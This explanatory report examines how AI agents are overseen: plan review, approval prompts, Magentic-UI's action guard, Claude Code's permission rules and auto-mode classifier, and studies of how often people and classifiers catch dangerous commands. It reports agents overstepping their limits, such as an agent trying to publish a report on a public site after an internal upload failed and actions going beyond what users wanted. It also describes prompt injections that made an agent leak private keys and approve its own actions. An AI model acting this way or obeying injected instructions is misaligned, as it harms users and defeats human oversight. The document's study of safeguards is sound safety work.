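| Task | Perceived risk | Original plan score | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | High | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
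| Credit card repayment | High | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair appointment | High | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Low | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | Low | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Low | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing slightly lowered the average plan score, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, though the differences between the group averages were not statistically significant. Part of this drop was inevitable, because three of the plans already had the top score and could only get worse. Users who change a good plan are correcting a problem that isn't there, and here such changes did more harm than good. In the alarm task, participants who edited the plan got significantly fewer correct results.

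Editing did help with the currency exchanges. The agent had put both transactions into one step, but it performed only one action per step, so it left one out. No one got the correct result without editing the plan, and only 10 to 13 per cent got it with editing, even though the tutorial had explained the format. This flaw is unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how often people would notice a wrong city or date.

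In a study by He et al., the plan for a trip to Japan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants could correct this only during execution, and those who supervised execution did significantly better. He et al. concluded that involving users in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning.

They also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The published figures imply that, in the groups that couldn't edit the plans, about 13 per cent of participants distrusted the flawed plans, roughly the same share as distrusted the good ones, averaged over the tasks. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request.

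The scoring makes this result look somewhat worse than it was. The credit card plan scored only 3, but it led to the correct result 78 per cent of the time without any help, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it always failed unless someone edited it, and only 11 to 20 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it distrusted it. The experiment can't show whether people read plans more carefully when the stakes are higher, because all the high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all the low-risk tasks had good ones.

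Being involved in planning increased participants' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and reduced their confidence in the plans. He and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate the whole task first, so the user can review both the plan and the simulated result before deciding whether to step in.

The success rates in this experiment don't apply to current agents, which make fewer mistakes. The finding about trust may still apply, because the flawed plans that better models do write could be just as convincing.

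### Plan review with newer models

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with more capable models in 2025. Using OpenAI's o4-mini and no human help, it completed 82.2 per cent of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. It correctly answered 42.5 per cent of the test questions in GAIA, which can require browsing, reading files and writing code, compared with 92 per cent for humans.

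They then used language models to simulate users on 162 GAIA questions. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own. It answered 42.6 per cent correctly with a simulated user running on the stronger o4-mini, and 51.9 per cent with one running on GPT-4o that had additional information about each question, including a human-written solution plan.

Plan review accounts for only part of these gains, because the simulated users also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer if it had none. The user with additional information supplied the final answer to 18 per cent of the questions. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. That holds only if the real person knows as much as the simulated one and reads every plan as carefully.

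They also observed twelve real users, whose tasks included the aquarium passes and tuna recipes. These are probably the same twelve people as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, since the tasks and several comments match. Seven edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. Five said the plans were wordy or combined several ideas in one step, and three were disappointed when the agent ignored their changes. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the twelve said they would like to use it frequently. The users seem to have used the plans mainly to say what they wanted, and less to look for the agent's mistakes.

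Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat interface in a study of 16 researchers, who worked on questions from their own projects. Both interfaces used the same agent, powered by GPT-4o. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they ran in Cocoa. They spent about 22 per cent of a 25-minute session on planning, which was not significantly more than they spent writing the equivalent prompts in the chat. They found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3) but no more useful.

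Neither study tested plan review on its own, so neither shows whether He and colleagues' result still holds. The chat version in the Cocoa study lacked both the editable plan and a way to correct each step's results directly, and either difference could be why participants found Cocoa easier to steer.

### What a plan leaves out

Even a good plan doesn't determine everything the agent will do. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of 717 tasks with top-scoring plans still ended in a wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in almost all the others it failed to produce a valid action. Better models make fewer such errors, but some choices can't be made in advance. If the traveller's hotel turns out to be full, the agent has to pick another or ask her. One person Zhou and colleagues observed said that if the agent had stopped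 when it ran into trouble, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were".

Other errors come from assumptions that aren't stated in the plan. When Magentic-UI looked up prices in the aquarium task, it assumed that the user was not a resident of Washington state. The step "find the ticket prices" looks equally sensible whether that assumption is right or wrong. Similarly, a traveller can't tell from "find the conference dates" that the agent will use an old page. A plan would be easier to check if it listed the facts it relied on, for example "arrive on 11 June, because the conference starts on 12 June".

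The user may also change her mind once she sees some results, as people did in the restaurant and recipe tasks. One Cocoa user wanted studies of practical applications, but found the agent's unexpected search terms useful and kept most of them. Feng and colleagues suggest shorter, partial plans for open-ended work, so the user can decide the next steps after seeing the first results. A detailed plan for such work takes time to review and may be obsolete after the first search.

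### Asking questions before planning

Answering a clarifying question is often less work for the user than reviewing a plan, because the question points her to one decision and she doesn't have to find the problem herself. Gemini CLI can pause its research to ask about the user's goals or offer her a choice between options. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests that users with only a rough idea ask its coding agent, Codex, to interview them and challenge their assumptions before it writes any code. Ronacher (2025), a software developer who doesn't use plan mode, has the agent ask him questions, answers them in a text editor and revises the resulting document with it until he is satisfied. These are recommendations and personal habits, not evidence of how many errors the questions prevent.

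Five of the twelve Magentic-UI users wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague. One said that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about the budget and whether the user is vegan. Two would rather answer several questions at once than be interrupted repeatedly, which is easier if the agent asks before it starts. Asking first matters more when the user plans to leave the agent alone. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification.

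Dong and colleagues' rule for weighing a question against its cost applies here too. Asking the traveller whether she minds leaving before 7 a.m. might take 15 seconds of her time, which costs about 13 cents at €30 an hour. If her answer has a one-in-twenty chance of saving ten minutes of rearranging the trip, the question is worth 25 cents. Asking which browser to use would take as long but wouldn't change the trip.

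Questions, like plans, depend on the agent recognizing what it doesn't know. An agent that trusts an outdated conference page has no reason to ask about the dates. The traveller could prevent the error by giving the dates in her request.

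## Where should an agent stop and wait for approval?

Plans and early questions can't settle every decision, so during the task the product also has to identify which actions need the user's approval. The Lisbon traveller may pay for a trip she doesn't want if the agent asks too rarely, but asking too often could make using it as much work as booking the trip herself.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed research on agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones. They list five practical ways to oversee such an agent:

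- Plan preview shows the intended workflow before any consequential action.
- Step confirmation pauses the agent when its next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope.
- Interruption, pausing and takeover let the user step in when circumstances change.
- Action explanation tells her why the agent considers a step appropriate.
- Reversible-action preference makes the agent choose drafts, dry runs or a recycle bin over permanent changes whenever the task allows.

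The list synthesizes other people's work and doesn't compare how many errors each mechanism prevents. The mechanisms also affect one another. A user can answer a confirmation request more easily if the agent explains the step, and an agent that only saves a draft has little reason to ask first.

### Reasons to stop

Chen and colleagues say that payments, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders each need an explicit oversight rule. High-impact actions generally require a preview, confirmation or approval, while a log and a check afterwards may be enough for low-risk navigation. An action can also need approval because it goes beyond the request or because the request leaves a choice open.

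| Reason to stop | Example from the Lisbon trip | What the software has to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Cancelling an earlier booking at a hotel that is now full | That she can't get the room back |
| Money | Paying €870 | A payment button |
| Credentials | Typing her airline password | A sensitive field |
| Message to someone else | Emailing the itinerary to a colleague | A send button and the recipient |
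| Outside the task | Joining the airline's loyalty scheme | What she asked for |
| Ambiguity | Two flights cost the same, but one lands at midnight | What she would care about |

Software can often recognize a payment or a password field from the page alone, but it has to compare the action with the user's request to recognize that the loyalty scheme is outside the task. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download one invoice from a customer portal, where a malicious banner contains an instruction to export the full session history as well. Exporting a file may be normal on that portal, and this export is wrong only because the user wanted a single invoice.

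An action's type is also a poor predictor of its consequences. A click can open a menu or confirm a deletion, so a product would be unusable if users had to approve every click and dangerous if no click needed approval.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI, the research browser agent whose plan editor the previous section described, handles this problem with what Mozannar and colleagues call an action guard. It works as follows:

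1. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is.
2. Before the agent acts, the guard looks up the label. It lets a "never" action run and shows the user a permission prompt for an "always" action.
3. For a "maybe" action, it sends the proposed action and the history of the task to a language model that acts as a judge.
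4. The judge answers only yes or no. If it answers yes, the user has to approve or refuse the action. If it answers no, the action runs.

The judge's instructions require approval for any action that could affect the user's safety or security, affect other people or organizations, or cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo. They also require it for any action that affects data integrity, privacy or the state of the system. When the judge is unsure, it has to ask the user. The instructions list submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing sensitive information as examples of actions that require approval, and an ordinary web search as one that does not.

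On the Lisbon trip, the agent could scroll through flights freely. The judge should let it click "sort by price" and should stop it at "pay now". The judge is less likely to stop it from choosing the flight that lands at midnight, because none of the four questions covers a choice the user left open or an action she never requested.

Magentic-UI also has a list of websites that the agent may visit without asking. For any other site, it shows the user the exact address, the page title and the agent's reason for going there.

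Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with 24 attacks and risky requests, including fake browser updates and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a page or file to mislead the agent. None succeeded with the default settings. The guard was only one of several protections, so the test doesn't show how often the judge is right. Another protection, a sandbox, limits the damage from a careless approval by running the agent in an isolated environment that contains none of the user's private files. When a user asked the agent to read a secret key, it requested permission, but it couldn't have found the key even if she had agreed.

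When the researchers then switched off the protections, prompt injections got the agent to send out private keys and to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. A permission prompt is useless if the agent can click "approve" itself, so the approval control has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Magentic-UI blocks the agent from the control page by default.

The twelve people who tried Magentic-UI disagreed about how often it should ask for approval. Six thought adding items to a shopping cart was too low-risk to need approval. Four wanted to approve payments. Two were happy with the number of prompts, and two others preferred more than were strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. The objection to the cart prompt fits the inequality for a single check, since the user can easily empty a cart and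 the prompt therefore prevents almost no loss.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Coding agents often rely on rules that users write in advance. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule requires a prompt and a deny rule blocks the action. travis.media's *Claude Code Permission Modes* gives an example in which the agent may build the project freely but has to ask before a "git push", which sends code to a shared repository. The agent can't use the delete command or read the ".env" file, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys.

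Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first matching rule applies. A broad permission therefore can't override a specific prohibition. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users can also write hooks, small programs that inspect each action before it runs. A hook can block an action, but Anthropic notes that approval from a hook doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

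A written instruction doesn't offer the same protection. Telling Claude never to push code without asking influences what the model tries to do, but Anthropic points out that Claude Code, the software around the model, enforces the permission rules, and an instruction in the prompt doesn't change them. If the user has already allowed push commands to run without approval, and the model stops following the instruction halfway through a long task, the push will go through.

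Rules are more predictable than a judging model but take less account of context. A rule that requires approval for "git push" produces the same prompt whether the change corrects a spelling mistake or breaks the company's website. The user also has to anticipate the danger when writing the rule. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer's setup that allows all shell commands and web access except for three commands, which would wipe the disk or his home folder. He reasons that everything else is recoverable, open to review in the version history or confined to a development environment.

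This approach applies the test of irreversibility very strictly and removes nearly all approval prompts. But the agent could still cause the same loss with a differently worded command. An agent allowed to run any command could also upload a password to someone else's server, which version history can't undo. The approach is reasonable in a sandbox without secrets or access to other systems, but much riskier on a computer where the user is logged into her company's accounts.

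Rules also have to cover runs when nobody is there to answer. Claude Code has a mode that blocks any action the user hasn't approved in advance, rather than showing a prompt. travis.media recommends it for unattended runs, where an unanswered prompt could hold up the work indefinitely.

### Confirmations and takeover in browser agents

Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems before designing their schedule of checks. The agents almost never paused to confirm that the work so far was correct. Some handed control to the user, but only when they couldn't continue without something such as a login or card details.

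When the agent hands over control for the traveller to type her card number, she can also check the basket before she pays. But if the browser has already stored her card details, the agent has no reason to hand over control, and she loses that chance to check. An agent that stops only when it is stuck also won't stop when it is confidently wrong.

Magentic-UI's coordinating model had instructions to try everything else before asking the user for help. In tests with a simulated user who had additional information about each question, it asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks, although it got 48 per cent of them wrong. It therefore reached a wrong answer without asking for help in at least 38 per cent of the tasks. Mozannar and colleagues say they settled on these instructions by informal trial because they had no data showing the right moments to interrupt.

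OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in 2025, showed users its browser live and let them take over at any time. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well Operator paused on its own when a request left a choice open. Operator made 59.1 per cent of the necessary pauses, and 58.7 per cent of its pauses were correct. Under the strict scoring, a pause counted as correct only if it came at exactly the right step. The figures concern choices such as which of two products to buy, so they don't show how reliably Operator asked before a payment or a deletion. They also don't describe newer products.

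### How software pauses an agent

Deciding to stop is only part of the problem, because the software also has to hold the action back and continue correctly afterwards. LangGraph, a framework that developers use to build agents, provides a function called interrupt for this purpose. LangChain, the company that makes it, describes how the function works. A developer could use it to protect the Lisbon payment like this:

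1. She places the interrupt inside the payment tool, before the line that pays. The tool then pauses every time the agent uses it, whether or not the model thinks of asking.
2. When the agent calls the tool, LangGraph stops and saves the agent's state under an identifier. If it saves the state in a database, the traveller can answer hours later.
3. The application shows her the details that the developer chose to pass on, such as the amount, the airline and the dates.
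4. Her answer goes back to the tool as the result of the interrupt. The tool then pays, pays with the details she corrected or abandons the payment.

LangGraph will wait indefinitely, but when it resumes, it restarts the whole node, the block of code that contains the interrupt, from the beginning. If that block reserves a hotel room before the interrupt, it will reserve a second room when the traveller answers. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or make them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect.

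A block can also contain several interrupts. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order, so developers have to keep that order fixed. If it changes between the pause and the restart, the traveller's "yes" to the hotel could be applied to the flight.

Prices and other conditions can also change during the pause. If the fare rises from €870 to €910 while the traveller is at lunch, her approval no longer covers the purchase. LangChain recommends checking prices, stock and policies again after a long wait. The agent should then pay only if the total is still €870 or less, and otherwise ask again. An attacker can also exploit the delay by changing the page between the decision and the click. Chen and colleagues discuss this danger even for very short delays.

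Similarly, if the traveller chooses a different hotel, she should see the new total before the agent pays. LangChain applies this principle to companies that handle approvals in a separate system. A changed request must go through that system as a new job, because the approval covered only the original.

LangGraph doesn't check that the approval prompt describes the action accurately. A developer could display only "Confirm booking?" or a description written by the agent. If that description gave the wrong date, the traveller would unknowingly approve a booking for another day. A safer prompt takes the amount, date and recipient directly from the values the tool will use.

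### Offering a choice instead of yes or no

Four of the twelve Magentic-UI users wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action. A yes-or-no prompt is especially unhelpful when the user doesn't know about the alternatives. Peng and colleagues studied this problem with blind and low-vision people, who can't glance at the screen to see which options an agent has passed over.

The researchers first gave four people a browser agent for a week and collected 638 requests, of which 576 were feasible. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but the researchers judged only 189 of these correct. In 113, the agent had made a mistake. In the other 182, it had made a choice that the user should have made. The request lacked a detail such as a travel date in 107 of these cases, and several options fitted the request equally well in the other 75. For example, when one participant asked for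 the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. The researchers counted such results as wrong even if the participant might have been satisfied with them, which is a rather strict standard.

Participants were later interviewed about some of these tasks, and in 95 per cent of the ambiguous cases they had been unaware of the alternatives. A prompt such as "Add this water to your cart?" wouldn't have helped them, because it doesn't show that other flavours exist.

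The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such moments. At each step, it first completes any action needed to reveal the options, such as sorting the products by price. It then answers questions about the page, such as whether several products fit the request. If the answer is yes, it gathers any details still needed for an informed choice and then pauses; otherwise it carries on. When it pauses, the user gets a short form with buttons or text fields that a screen reader can read, along with any values the website has filled in by default.

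Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. They compared it with Operator and with a simpler agent told to pause whenever the user's preference seemed unclear.

| | Simple instruction | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of necessary pauses made | 18.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 60.0% | 58.7% | 59.7% |
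| Success when a pause was necessary | 18.0% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Success when no pause was necessary | 33.1% | 55.5% | 44.8% |

Simply telling a model to ask when it is unsure worked badly. Morae made more of the necessary pauses than Operator, but about four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. It also did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause, so its overall success rate was only slightly higher (55.2 per cent compared with 53.1 per cent).

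That overall result depends on how many of the tasks require a pause. At these success rates, Morae completes more tasks than Operator only if that share is above about 42 per cent. In the field study, at least 32 per cent of the feasible requests required a pause, and at exactly 32 per cent Operator would complete slightly more tasks. Operator ran on a different model that OpenAI had trained specifically to use browsers, so Morae's method might do better with a stronger model.

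Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the agent from the field study for nine tasks each. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the original agent. They also made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae, averaging 4.0, compared with 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the original agent. Morae took longer, at 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for the original agent. All ten preferred Morae.

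Part of Morae's advantage comes from better accessibility, not its pauses. Morae played sounds for clicks and typing and confirmed when it had finished, while Operator showed its browser as a stream of pictures that screen readers can't read. The basic finding probably also applies to sighted people who leave an agent alone, because they don't see the alternatives either. But they may be less willing to accept the extra time, and even among the study's ten participants, one said they were comfortable letting the agent proceed. Peng and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for a pause to the user and the action, so that the agent stops more readily for a payment than for scrolling.

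### Undo, drafts and delayed sending

If the user can easily reverse an action, she can check it afterwards instead of approving it beforehand. Suppose an agent renames 100 files and gets two names wrong. At ten seconds per prompt, approving each name in advance would take the user almost 17 minutes. Reading the finished list might take two minutes, and correcting the two errors another minute. Checking afterwards also lets her judge the actual result instead of a description of it.

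Recycle bins and saved copies of files let users undo a change after it is made. Peng and colleagues recommend a similar check at the end of a task, such as "Page numbers added. Accept or undo?", with a quick link to the changes.

A draft leaves the final action to the user. The agent can write the email to the traveller's colleague without asking, because nothing happens until the traveller sends it. Staged execution applies the same idea to a longer task. The agent does all the reversible work first, such as filling the basket, and then needs only one approval, for the payment.

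Delayed sending holds an outgoing message for a short time so that the user can cancel it. If she doesn't respond, the message goes out, whereas a draft would stay unsent. A 30-second delay therefore helps only if she is watching during those 30 seconds.

All these methods fail once an action has effects outside the system the user controls. Deleting her copy of a sent email won't make her colleague forget what he read. If the agent enters her password on a fake website, she can change the password but can't recover anything the thief has already copied. Even an action she can officially reverse may already have had consequences. For example, if her colleague has booked the same flight to travel with her, he will have to travel alone or change his plans if she cancels.

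Saved states have a similar limit. Returning an agent to an earlier point restores its record of the task but does not cancel the hotel reservation. If the traveller goes back and repeats the booking step, she may end up with two rooms. Four Magentic-UI users asked to be able to change a completed step and continue from there. This would be safe for a search, but for a booking the agent would first have to cancel the old room.

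Undo can also have a deadline, as with free cancellation on a hotel booking. The user will probably notice a badly named file the next time she opens the folder, but she may not miss a wrongly deleted one until the recycle bin has automatically emptied. Permanent deletion therefore needs its own check.

For the Lisbon trip, the agent could search, fill the basket and draft the email without asking. It would need the traveller's approval to pay and to send the email. If two flights fit her request equally well, it should let her choose.

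## Do people notice dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Asking the Lisbon traveller to approve the payment and the email protects her only if she notices a wrong date or recipient. The most extensive data on this come from Claude Code, whose users long had to approve most file edits and shell commands one at a time.

### How users respond to permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to act. Anthropic took this as a sign that many people approved prompts by reflex.

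Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as permissive, such as allowing any Python program. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

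*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

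A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of prompts, and someone who never reads them approves 100 per cent. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may send it back to change one of them, even if nothing in it is dangerous. She has much less to disagree with in a single command.

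The settings are better evidence that people find the prompts annoying, although bypassing them can be sensible in a sandbox. None of these figures measures how often people notice dangerous actions. To measure that, researchers have to choose an action they know is dangerous, show it to people and count how many refuse it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

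Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands they were asked to approve, or 13.6 per cent. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five dangerous commands in six. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either. If the least careful testers worked fastest and so saw the most prompts, detection would be lower late in a session even if nobody got tired.

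The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, which suggests the two had trouble with the same commands.

The experiment probably understates how well developers protect their own work, because a developer whose customer database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt than a tester with nothing to lose. But some testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product, and it promotes automated review as a way to leave its models running for hours.

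### Higher detection rates in two smaller studies

Two independent studies also measured how often people approve actions they should refuse. Both found much higher detection rates than Anthropic's experiment did, though neither was a replication of it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action.

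In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file that contained the raw invoice data. Each of four groups saw a different kind of prompt. The table includes the group that saw a conventional prompt and the group whose prompt explained the action's consequences.

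| Study and prompt | Reviewers | Harmful or unauthorized actions | Detection rate | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard prompt | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% | Not given |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |

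The studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. In the two smaller ones, between 39 and 50 per cent of the actions were wrong, so participants often had reason to look closely. They also made at most 18 decisions each, and Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. Anthropic's study design is closer to the experience of a developer, who may answer dozens of prompts about technical commands before a dangerous one appears.

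The number of prompts made little difference in Yan's study. In a second group, a model handled eight of the routine actions and left the other ten actions to the participants. They refused 54 per cent of the unauthorized actions, no more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic measured. But it suggests that removing a few prompts won't make people good at judging the rest.

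A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an unauthorized action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time. In 56 of these cases, they had said before the task that the agent should never take the action, but they still approved it in 24 of them. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how much a prompt protects them.

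Some participants may have approved these actions because they changed their minds about what they wanted. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. If that action is excluded, the group's detection rate rises to 68 per cent.

### How automated review works in Claude Code

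Anthropic calls the automated reviewer in auto mode a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an action normally goes through these stages:

1. Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, since dangerous commands could otherwise skip the review.
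2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. A developer can usually inspect and reverse such edits with version control.
3. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions to reduce false alarms.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

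The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may not have enough information to determine whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up.

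By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent install software the project already lists as necessary. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

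The user can lift many blocks by naming the exact action in a message. To allow a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, she must also name the branch. She can also add restrictions, such as "don't push", which the classifier enforces even if its default rules would allow the action. Unlike a deny rule, such a restriction stops applying if Claude Code leaves it out when summarizing a long conversation.

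After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing the user permission prompts. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with other work.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still advised using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow on those plans. A check on 12 November for the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found that interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs, and sessions in organizations using Anthropic's settings for the US health-privacy law HIPAA, still start in Manual mode unless someone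 chooses otherwise.

### How far can users rely on the automated reviewer?

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The model graded 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

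These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then turn up in about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Auto mode was also opt-in at the time, and the users who chose it may have been more experienced or had less dangerous work.

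In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In one case, an employee said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

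Unclear requests seem to cause far more trouble than obviously dangerous commands. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in April, before it became the default, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these were file edits that never reached the classifier. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use because Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, but the 89 per cent from Anthropic's experiment applies only to clearly dangerous commands.

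In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage when any reviewer makes a mistake.

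An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher defeated auto mode later in August, in a small number of trials.

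### What is a permission prompt worth?

Suppose each command has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1,000 loss. Without review, the expected loss is $1 per command. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, taking ten seconds to answer a prompt costs about 17 cents.

At the testers' average detection rate of 13.6 per cent, the prompt prevents about 14 cents of loss, which is 3 cents less than it costs the developer to answer. By the rule for a single check, it isn't worth showing. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, it prevents only 5 cents of loss. Even the 17 per cent rate that testers achieved early in a session would barely cover the cost.

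At 89 per cent detection, automated review saves 89 cents per command without taking any of the developer's time. Its drawbacks are the computing cost, a short delay and occasional false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to find another way to do the task. If that costs the developer $5, a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent adds an average of 2 cents per command.

Asking the developer to approve commands the automated reviewer allowed would gain very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the reviewer had missed, so a second check would save about half a cent at these stakes. The check would pay for itself only if a dangerous command could cost more than about $29,000. The developer would probably look harder at a command with such high stakes, especially if she saw few other prompts, which would lower the threshold.

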